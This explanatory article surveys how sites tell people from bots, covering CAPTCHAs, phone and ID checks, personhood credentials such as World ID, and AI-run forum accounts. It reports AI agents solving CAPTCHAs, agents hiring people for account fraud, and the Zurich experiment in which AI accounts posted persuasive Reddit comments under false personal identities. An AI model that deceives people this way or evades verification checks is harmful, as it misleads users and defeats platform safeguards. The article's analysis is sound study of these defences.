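By 2014 software could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy. In reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, Google had already begun asking people to pick out objects in photographs instead. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compares 1,400 people's results on 14,000 puzzles with those of the fastest published attacks.

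| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: correct | Software: seconds | Software: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA photographs | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha photographs | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The software figures come from other researchers' experiments, so this is not a direct comparison. For distorted text, the human figure measures how often people agreed with each other, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. Even so, software did better than people on every type in the table. At the rates for reCAPTCHA photographs, requiring three passes in a row would admit 61% of programs but only 53% of people.

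A year later, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported software that solved 100% of the puzzles. It had to solve about as many as people did to pass reCAPTCHA.

By then, Google had made the puzzles a fallback. When a user clicks the box marked "I'm not a robot", version 2 of reCAPTCHA examines the browser, its cookies and its history, and shows photographs only if these don't sufficiently suggest that the user is human. Version 3 runs without showing the user anything. According to *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), it gives each visitor a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), and the site sets the passing score. Visitors who score below it may still get the photographs.

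These scores depend largely on whether a browser's history looks ordinary. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that version 2 relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, and they warn that people without a convincing history may lose access to services they need. Mistaking software for a person matters more now that people can send AI agents to shop for them. An agent working in its owner's signed-in browser benefits from the owner's history, so a high score may only mean that a person used that browser recently.

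### What AI agents can do with puzzles now

In May 2025, the best agents tested in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) scored 53 percentage points below people on 20 types of interactive puzzle. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 new test puzzles of the same types. Two people solved 94.1% of them, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49% and 69%. The gap between people and the best agent had shrunk to about 25 points, although the agents in the two studies used different controls. A small open model trained on such puzzles solved 70.5% at the first attempt and 86% within five attempts.

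On the real reCAPTCHA service, free models running on an ordinary laptop passed 92.6% of Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 500 sessions.

Agents do much worse when the site also checks how they reached the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of simulated puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the plain puzzles and 62% of the harder versions. For eight of the types, the researchers also ran a version that accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags looked plausible. Claude's score on those types fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%.

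New puzzle designs can also restore the human advantage, at least for a while. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), leading models solved 80% to 100% of some existing puzzle types but less than 10% of puzzles from 27 new types, which people found easy. Part of that gap exists because the team tested its designs on models first and kept those that the models usually failed. None of these studies included today's strongest models, so current agents can probably do better than these figures.

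Liu and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA must keep software's success rate close to zero, since one success can give an agent access to sensitive data. That standard is sensible for a page that protects something valuable. For a site trying to prevent mass sign-ups, the effort each success takes matters more. A program that passes half the time needs two attempts per account on average, which hardly slows it down.

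A CAPTCHA can also fail without any AI. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", sweatshop-like businesses that pay people to solve puzzles for bots. A human does solve the puzzle, so the test result is correct, but a program then uses the account. Harder puzzles don't fix this, because a hired worker can solve any puzzle that an ordinary customer can.

### What a phone number costs

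Phone verification takes an honest user perhaps half a minute, but dishonest users can buy the text-message codes from companies that run thousands of SIM cards to receive them.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) presents an index of these sellers' prices. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), appeared in *Science* and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025 and the cost of 10,000 verifications at those prices.

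| Verification for | Average price | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr or Shopify | $0.08 | $800 |
| X or Instagram | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn | $0.11 | $1,100 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $1,200 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $8,900 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Average platform, British number | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Average platform, US number | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Average platform, Japanese number | $4.93 | $49,300 |

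The thirty accounts that praise the kettle would cost $3.60 on Amazon, probably less than the profit on one kettle.

These are list prices, and purchases often fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts too, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a verification from $0.08 to $0.38, and the cost of 10,000 accounts to about $3,800. The buyer may also need software and internet connections that hide where the accounts come from.

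Telegram and WhatsApp accounts cost more partly because other users can see which country the phone number is from, so a foreign campaign needs local numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where a campaign can easily use an account registered in one country to discuss another country's election.

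Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, thinks high SIM prices probably reduce malicious activity, though the index measures only prices. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index should show whether prices rise once the law takes effect.

### How document and face checks work

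Identity verification usually has four steps:

1. **Capture.** The user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video.
2. **Document test.** Software looks for signs that the document is forged, altered or expired.
3. **Liveness check.** Software tests whether the face is live. An active check asks the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyzes the picture.
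4. **Face match.** Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something false in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds synthetic or recorded video directly into the software. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2022), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, lists the two separately, and they require different defences. Examining the picture more closely may reveal a mask, but to stop an injection attack, the software must also establish that the picture came from a real camera. Nikon's signing system failed on a similar point.

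The steps also protect against different kinds of fraud. Someone who puts his own photograph on a forged licence has to beat only the document test, because his face is real and matches the picture. A thief with a genuine stolen passport passes the document test but has to beat the face checks. Someone who takes a seller's money to open an account with her own passport passes every step, just as workers in a CAPTCHA farm pass CAPTCHAs. A chain of checks therefore protects against each kind of fraud only as well as the step that can detect it. But honest users have to pass every step, so if each of three tests wrongly rejects 5% of people and the errors are independent, about 14% of honest applicants fail at least one.

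### How often document and face checks fail

The best independent evidence comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says* describes the department's tests of commercial products for the document, liveness and matching steps. The table shows how many products met the department's minimum standards for two of these steps in its latest programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally.

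| Step | Products tested | Accepted few enough fakes | Rejected few enough real documents or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document test | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Active liveness check | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness check | 12 | 1 | 8 |

The document results are the worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one of the seven products met the minimum for both errors. Another rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, so a fake was more than three times as likely to pass as a real licence. (The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and a government laboratory supplied the fakes.)

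Liveness products vary almost as much. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that a passive product from Paravision accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users, in 2.3 seconds. An active one from Idemia accepted 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. The other eleven passive products all accepted too many attacks, while half of the active ones met the standard, so Paravision's claim that passive checks are no longer the weaker option is true only of its own product. The figures cover only presentation attacks, so they don't measure how well these products resist injected video.

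The base rate matters here too. Suppose 10,000 people take a liveness check and 1% of them are attackers. With Idemia's error rates, the check rejects 97 attackers and 475 honest people, so 83% of those it rejects are honest. With Paravision's, it rejects 98 attackers and at most 50 honest people, so at most about a third of those it rejects are honest. A site that treats every failed face scan as attempted fraud could therefore wrongly accuse many of its customers.

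Face matching is the most mature step. Ten of 16 products met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The tests used consumer smartphones and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, so conditions were fairly close to a real sign-up.

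An average can hide differences between groups of users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia's claim that its liveness product caught every attack in each gender, race and skin tone group in an earlier round of the department's tests. The department had not published the results at the time. The claim covers only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the product rejected honest users from some groups more often than others.

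### What honest users pay

Each puzzle wastes little time, but the total is large. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, or just under six seconds per session. They concluded that the system came at an immense cost and provided no security, and that sites should stop using it.

Sites also lose customers. In a follow-up experiment by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 174 of 574 people gave up, even though they were paid. Those who were given the puzzles while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. The task included ten puzzles, so a site that sets only one would presumably lose fewer people.

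Some people can't pass certain checks at all. Von Ahn and colleagues warned in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail puzzles that depend on colour. Blind users often have to rely on audio puzzles, and in one older study people got only 39% to 43% of these right, compared with 80% for distorted text. A document check shuts out anyone without an accepted document. Sites can offer a manual review instead, but that costs money, and fraudsters can try to deceive the reviewer.

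Anonymity is hard to restore once a check has removed it. The conflict that Goldberg and colleagues describe between privacy, free speech and authenticity is mild for puzzles, severe for passport checks, and somewhere in between for phone checks, depending on the country. The photo ID rules that help make fake Japanese accounts expensive also tie an honest user's phone number to a name, which matters to someone who wants to criticise an employer or a government.

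Stored documents can also leak. On October 3, 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at a company it used for customer support. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. The hackers said they had more than 2 million, a figure Discord has not confirmed. They also took names, usernames and email addresses.

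Discord's contractor had used the documents to review appeals about users' ages. Someone whose age is misjudged may therefore have to send a passport to another company to appeal. Users can't change their faces as they would a leaked password, and a stolen photograph of a real document may help a thief pass a document check elsewhere. Discord stressed that the breach was at its contractor, 5CA, and not in its own systems. By February 2026, another outside company that verified identities for Discord had come under scrutiny over its handling of user data, according to Fortune (2026).

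### The price of each fake account

The best argument for these checks is that each can make fake accounts more expensive, even though none keeps out every bot. An attacker who needs thousands of accounts pays the extra cost for each one, while an honest user normally has to pass the check only once. The added expense matters more now that AI can write the posts, because accounts make up a larger share of what a campaign costs.

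The price depends on more than the check:

cost per useful account = cost of one attempt / (share of attempts that pass × share of accounts that last long enough to be useful)

An Amazon verification costs $0.12. If 90% of attempts pass and half of the accounts last long enough to post a review, each useful account costs $0.27. If the site gets better at finding fake accounts and only 5% last that long, the cost rises to $2.67. Honest customers face no new demands at sign-up, but the site still has to avoid deleting real accounts by mistake.

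A higher price deters buyers only if it exceeds what an account is worth to them. A spammer who earns $0.05 per account loses money even at $0.12. A kettle seller who makes $10 on each sale can recover the cost of thirty $0.27 accounts, about $8, with one extra sale. If a document check raised the price to $20 per account, thirty would cost $600, and the seller would need 60 extra sales to break even. Ten thousand accounts would cost $200,000, which would probably stop most commercial spam but not a government trying to influence an election.

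The $20 is only an illustration, because there is no price index for document checks like the one for phone numbers. But people do sell accounts that have already passed such checks. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, found sellers offering TikTok accounts they described as verified under China's real-name rules, and Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Buyers of the advertising accounts are also paying for the account's good standing, so these prices don't show what it costs to defeat a document check.

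A document check also raises the price of an account much less if the site lets one passport open thirty accounts. The same is true of a liveness check used alone, as on X, because it shows that a face is real but not whether it has signed up before. To limit each person to one account, the site has to compare each applicant with everyone who has already joined, by document number, face or iris scan, which usually means keeping the kind of records that leaked from Discord's contractor.

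## Credentials that prove one person without naming them

Discord's contractor lost identity documents, and McConvey's *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (2026) describes another breach, at a company that checks such documents. A personhood credential is meant to limit each customer to one account without revealing the customer's name.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, drew on decades of research into anonymous credentials and set two requirements for such a system:

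1. **One credential per person.** An issuer, such as a government, company or nonprofit, gives each person at most one credential. Expiry dates or repeated checks make it harder for anyone else to use it.
2. **Unlinkable activity.** The holder has a different pseudonym at each site, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

The proposal assumes that AI can't convincingly pass as a person offline, which stops it from enrolling, or break state-of-the-art cryptography, which stops it from forging a credential.

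### One credential at two websites

The second requirement usually depends on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that their colours differ without saying which is red. He puts the pens behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the pens were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which pen is red.

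A personhood credential uses arithmetic instead of pens. Suppose the kettle's buyer wants to join both the shopping site and a political forum. In the version that Adler and colleagues sketch, the steps are roughly these:

1. An issuer checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list that has, say, a million entries.
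3. When she signs up at the shopping site, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the million public keys, without revealing which.
4. The phone also combines the private key with the site's name to compute a code, called a nullifier, and proves that it did so correctly. The site stores this code, say 7F3A.
5. If she tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce 7F3A again, and the site refuses.
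6. At the forum, the same calculation with a different name gives an unrelated code, say C219.

If the two sites compare their databases, they find no code in common. The issuer can't help them, because the calculation needs a private key and the issuer has only the public ones. Storing scrambled passport numbers would protect her less, since anyone with a list of passport numbers could scramble them all and look for matches.

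The protection covers only the credential. If she gives both sites the same email address or visits both from the same internet connection, they may still link her accounts. She is also easier to identify when the list is short. If only 50 people have enrolled, the proof narrows her down to one of 50.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to a single global one, so that nobody has to depend on one institution. However, having several issuers loosens the limit on accounts per person. If the shopping site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts, and the seller would need at least ten people to create thirty fake customers.

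### How issuers find duplicates

The cryptography only stops people from using one credential twice. The issuer has to make sure nobody gets two, and Adler and colleagues describe three ways to do it.

| Basis | How the issuer looks for duplicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Records which document numbers people have already used | About 850 million people have no official ID |
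| Iris, palm or fingerprint scans | Compares each scan with earlier ones | The issuer handles sensitive data, and applicants have to trust the scanner |
| Vouching | Examines who vouches for whom | One person may enrol through two separate social circles |

Documents work best when they contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, as many passports do. A photograph of a driving licence is much easier to fake, as the US government's tests of document checks showed. The issuer can record that someone has used a document number without recording which key that person received.

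Vouching systems rely on people's judgements of each other instead of documents or body scans. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews such systems. They usually need an initial group of trusted members, and they have stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the best known, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a newer proposal, PACT, which would rely on things people already have, such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an honest user. A phone number can cost about ten cents.

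Government documents may soon become much more practical in the EU, where every member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the identity record in the wallet and then sign a batch of digital tokens without seeing them. The holder's browser uses up one token at each site, and the token reveals only that a trusted issuer signed it. If Alice reads three sites, each counts one visitor, and nobody can tell that the three visitors are the same person.

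This design doesn't yet meet the first requirement, because the current specification lets a wallet holder create several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym can collect its own batch of tokens. A phone can compute a zero-knowledge proof for these wallets in under a second, but the EU's reference app does not enable these proofs.

### World ID

World ID, the largest biometric system, comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. (Adler and Hitzig also worked at OpenAI when they wrote their proposal, in which they state that they endorse no particular system.) To enrol, a person visits a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not enrolled before.

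World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By 2026 it counted about 18 million verified people, according to Porcelli. In October 2026 it opened its identity app to people in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that the app's "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb. Downloads will therefore not measure how many people have a credential.

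Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that a signed copy of the Orb's image stays on the user's phone. That reduces the risk of photographs leaking from a central database. But World still has to compare each new iris with some record of the earlier ones to recognise someone who tries to enrol twice, so the system can't keep everything on users' phones.

World announced partnerships with Zoom and Tinder in April 2026, and its Zoom check became available to all Zoom enterprise customers on October 18. The check compares the Orb's image with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days.

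The investment firms Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck are among the first partners. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. World launched tools for banks at the same time. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes them as combining liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents. Torpey reports that World's announcement named no bank as a customer.

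Several regulators have acted against the project:

- **Hong Kong**, May 2024: the privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- **Kenya**, May 2025: the High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained people's consent by giving them cryptocurrency.
- **Philippines**, October 2025: the privacy commission told it to stop, on the ground that the same kind of reward made consent invalid.

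Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also restricted World at various times, though Adler and colleagues note that some governments had lifted their restrictions by 2024. World's general defence is that users keep control of their data. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that people don't have to hand their photos to anyone at World, and pointed to the project's open-source code. That defence partly addresses Hong Kong's concern about images, although the Orb still has to photograph everyone. It doesn't address the rulings in Kenya and the Philippines, which were about paying people to agree.

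### Presence is not authorship

A valid credential shows only that a person enrolled and that someone or something with access to that person's device used the credential. The person may not have written the post, or even read it. If the shopping site required credentials, the seller's friend could still post his invented review and the buyer could still post the one her chatbot wrote, and both reviews would have the same badge.

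Porcelli acknowledges this limit. In the Clear Human Web, a publisher can get a badge showing that a person vouches for a website, even if a machine wrote every page. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, aim to prove that a participant is reputable as well as real and unique. A reputation might help a shopper decide whether to believe a review, but it wouldn't show who wrote the review either.

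Credentials can expose a kind of deception that checks on content miss. Adler and colleagues describe someone who uses AI to run a network of accounts that repost real people's political opinions. Humans wrote all the posts, so detectors and watermark checks would not flag them. Using credentials to limit the number of accounts per person would shrink the network.

Adler and colleagues concede that someone could hand a verified dating account to an AI agent and use it to deceive people. They reply that one deceptive profile does less harm than hundreds. This is convincing for fake reviews and online polls, where the deception depends on having many accounts, but less so for dating fraud, because an agent can hold many conversations at once from a single account. The site would also have to limit how many people each account can contact.

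### Selling and lending

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, shows what can happen when credentials are worth money. People proved they were human and unique by all taking tests at the same time, and their accounts earned rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that hidden pools of accounts soon appeared. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and at best paid the participants to keep passing the tests.

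By May 2022, according to Porcelli's summary of the findings, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, an online discussion of the same research, notes that three entities held about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The tests largely kept out bots, but the system still failed to give each person one independent account. Idena had only several thousand members and paid them directly, so it probably created a stronger incentive to sell accounts than a shopping site would. Its members also had less to lose than people who need their credential for everyday services.

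AI agents can now look for willing people themselves. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 job offers on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where agents hire people. At least 99 of the offers came through software connections, though a human may have been behind some. Eight offers involved credential or account fraud, with a median price of $13 per worker. Four were for standing in for another person, at a median of $60 an hour.

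Thirty verified accounts at $13 each would cost the kettle seller $390, about a hundred times as much as thirty Amazon phone verifications. At a profit of $10 per kettle, the seller would need 39 extra sales to recover the cost. This is only a rough guide, because the offers were not for personhood credentials and workers had filled few of the advertised places.

The price could also turn out lower. Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to sell their only credential, but the feature that protects privacy also lets people sell access to one site at a time. Someone who never shops at the kettle site could rent out their one account there and keep using the credential everywhere else.

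### Remedies and their privacy costs

**Rate limits** cost the least privacy, since the site needs only the stored code to count what each holder does. They have to cover activity as well as accounts. In Porcelli's design, the number of pages a person or their software can fetch in a given period is at most

sessions × pages allowed per minute × minutes per session

An eight-hour session with a limit of 60 pages a minute allows 28,800 pages, far more than anyone could read, but a tighter limit would interrupt people who browse quickly. Porcelli also mentions experimental schemes that would punish renting, for example by revealing a token's owner after too many uses or by letting the renter steal the owner's secret. Nobody has adapted them to this design, and the first could expose someone who exceeds the limit by mistake.

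**Re-checks** require the original holder to prove their presence again. They work well against a thief, who can't supply the right face, but less well against renting, because the holder is willing to help, as Idena's paid participants were. Checking a face every few minutes would make renting more expensive, but it would also mean filming the holder of an anonymous credential almost constantly. World's Zoom check is more modest, but its badge lasts 30 days, so by day 29 it is weak evidence of who is on the call.

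**Revocation** is easy at a single site, which can block the code 7F3A without learning whose it is. The holder can't return with a new account unless they have a credential from another issuer. But other sites can't recognise the same person, so each must discover the abuse for itself. To ban the holder everywhere, somebody would have to link the account to the credential, which breaks the second requirement.

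Lost phones cause a similar problem. An issuer can tell which key to cancel only if it keeps records linking people to keys, and those records are sensitive. Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire quickly, or backup codes. The tokens in Porcelli's current design contain no lasting code, so a site can end an abusive session but can't keep the visitor out for the rest of the period.

**Delegated credentials** let people use AI agents openly instead of lending them an account. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove that a real person is behind it without naming them. If the agent misbehaves, the site can suspend that person's right to send others.

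*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a more detailed version, in which the owner signs a credential specifying what the agent may do. In its example, Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes similar tokens that link an agent to a person and limit its powers.

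These designs make it easier to hold the owner responsible, but a credential that contains the owner's lasting identifier also lets sites link the agent's activities. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymous version has the opposite problem, since a personhood credential alone doesn't show whom to sue over an agent's actions.

### Power, exclusion, coercion and anonymous speech

If many sites require a credential, a person whose issuer refuses to grant or renew one loses access to all of them at once. Porcelli points out that a state could do this by revoking someone's wallet identity, although tokens they already hold would work until the end of the period. Adler and colleagues argue that competing issuers, outside audits and open-source software would limit this power. Competition helps only if sites accept several issuers, but accepting several also lets each person open more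 accounts.

A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and strong anonymity would make the fake credentials hard for outsiders to spot. Porcelli proposes removing such an issuer from the list that sites trust, but it is still unclear who should maintain that list.

Some people would be unable to get a credential. Porcelli's system excludes anyone without an EU wallet or a suitable device, and World's excludes people who can't reach an Orb or don't want a scan. Adler and colleagues recommend that sites accept several kinds of credential and require them only for extra features. They also argue that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. Both points are reasonable, but the recommendation works only if sites follow it, and they may find it simpler to demand one credential from everyone.

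Coercion is harder to address. An employer, a relative or a criminal may pressure someone to enrol or to hand over an account. Some of World's financial partners plan to keep Orbs in their offices, and an employee may find it hard to refuse a scan even if it is optional. Adler and colleagues propose expiry dates and regular re-checks to limit the use of transferred or stolen credentials. These don't protect someone under continuing pressure, who will pass every re-check. The limit on accounts makes each victim less useful, because controlling a hundred accounts at a site means controlling many people.

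The burden on anonymous speech may be the most serious objection. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers might discount posts from people without credentials, much as they might distrust unsigned photographs. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents. Even people with a credential may keep quiet if they suspect that someone can trace it, and few can check the cryptography themselves.

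Defenders of personhood credentials mainly reply that the likely alternative is worse, since sites overwhelmed by AI accounts may start to demand passports. This is a strong argument for replacing a passport check with a personhood credential, but a much weaker one for adding a credential to a forum that now requires no verification.

### What users want

Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials* (2025). Many were sceptical, partly because a new technology might have unknown risks. Their willingness to use a credential depended on what data it required, who issued it and what it was for. Some thought credentials would make online games and paid surveys fairer.

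Participants often considered face recognition more resilient than fingerprints. When Ide and Sharma asked them to help design a system, they suggested periodic biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of issuers. The checks and supervision would make the credential harder to misuse, but the checks would increase the data collected and supervision would increase the state's influence, which are two of the main objections to such systems. The study included only 23 interviews, too few to show how common these preferences are.

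People will also need to judge which requests for data to accept, because an EU wallet can hold many credentials besides proof of identity. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) reports a study in five languages in which 1,024 people decided whether to give a website the credential it asked for. The study tested an assistant that showed expert recommendations, other users' opinions or both. Such an assistant might help against a trick that Adler and colleagues warn about, in which a dishonest site asks people to upload a photo of their ID, supposedly to renew their personhood credential.

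## AI-run accounts in forums and surveys

A forum that demands a credential or a face scan burdens every honest member, so it helps to know how many of its accounts AI systems run. The figures people usually cite don't measure that.

### What web traffic figures count

The security company Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, found that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives 35.5% for July to September. That figure covers all requests, including those for the images and scripts that a person's browser loads with each page. TechnologyChecker says Imperva's figure is higher because Imperva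 protects traffic where bots concentrate, such as visits to login and checkout pages.

Web traffic figures don't show how many fake people take part in online conversations. According to PPC Land, people made 43.5% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, non-AI automation 47.9%, Google's main crawler 4.5% and other AI bots only 4.2%. Most AI traffic isn't conversation. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that crawlers collecting training data made up 68% of the AI-driven traffic seen by the company HUMAN Security.

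Suppose 1,000 people each open four pages of a forum and one crawler copies 6,000 pages. Bots then make 60% of the requests, although people wrote every post. If somebody adds thirty AI accounts that each post once a day, the percentage barely changes.

### Estimates of AI posts and AI accounts

The largest recent count of posts comes from Pangram, whose browser extension labels posts as AI or human while people scroll. Pangram classified 13.8% of 1,002,627 posts as AI-generated, according to PPC Land. Users of the extension saw these posts on five platforms between April and July 2026. The share classified as AI-generated varied widely by platform and kind of post.

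| Content | Pangram's result |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, posts over 250 words | More than 40% fully AI |
| X, long articles | 23.9% fully AI, 22.9% mixed |
| X, overall | 10.0% AI |
| Reddit, top-level posts | 11.6% AI |
| Reddit, replies | 98.1% human |

Pangram's false positive rate is low enough that mistaken flags probably matter little. The sample is a bigger problem, because people who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts, and the count excludes posts under 50 words, including most quick replies.

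Pangram's data also counts texts, not accounts. LinkedIn has the most AI writing of the five platforms, but its members mostly post under their own names, and the site gives them a button that rewrites their drafts with AI. A manager who uses it is still a real person with one account. An AI-run account that posts one-line replies, however, would not appear in the data.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched for AI text in 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. To avoid false positives, the researchers set a very strict threshold and examined only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left about 9 million of 38 million. The highest monthly share in any forum was about 8.5%, in the teenagers forum in February 2023. Discussion forums had the least, and the politics forum never exceeded 1.3%. The researchers call their estimate very conservative. *Informational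 Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) gives no total for Reddit because its sample of AI text would have to represent all the AI text on the site, and its detector only partly separates AI comments from human ones.

The evidence on accounts is older. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) cites a 2017 estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts look like bots. That estimate predates chatbots that can hold a convincing conversation, and "bot-like" accounts can include harmless ones that post automatic news or weather updates. Counting only accounts that reveal they are bots, like those on which Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their detectors, would give a minimum, because a careful operator's accounts don't reveal this. There is no reliable current estimate of the share of accounts that AI runs on any large platform.

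### The Zurich experiment on Change My View

One operation is well documented because the people who ran it revealed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum Change My View without telling anyone. The forum had 3.8 million users at the time, according to Ho (2025). Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and a poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

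*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers used 34 accounts to post three kinds of comment. Generic comments responded to the post. Personalised ones also used the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had inferred from their earlier posts. For the third kind, the team trained GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas. For each comment, the system generated sixteen replies, a language model picked the best in a tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay.

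PC Gamer reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, but this comparison is weaker than it sounds. The AI posted the best of sixteen drafts, while the human figure covers ordinary users, some of whom may have cared more about arguing than persuading. The researchers also didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. A delta shows that a poster reported a change of mind at the time, but not whether it lasted.

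The comments also included false personal histories, so the result can't show how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much from lies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found accounts posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. In 43%, the account claimed a social or professional identity or a particular life experience, and 65% cited personal experience as a source of authority. The archive doesn't show which model or method produced each comment, so outsiders can't use it to test whether personalisation helped. The experimenters' preprint is no longer online.

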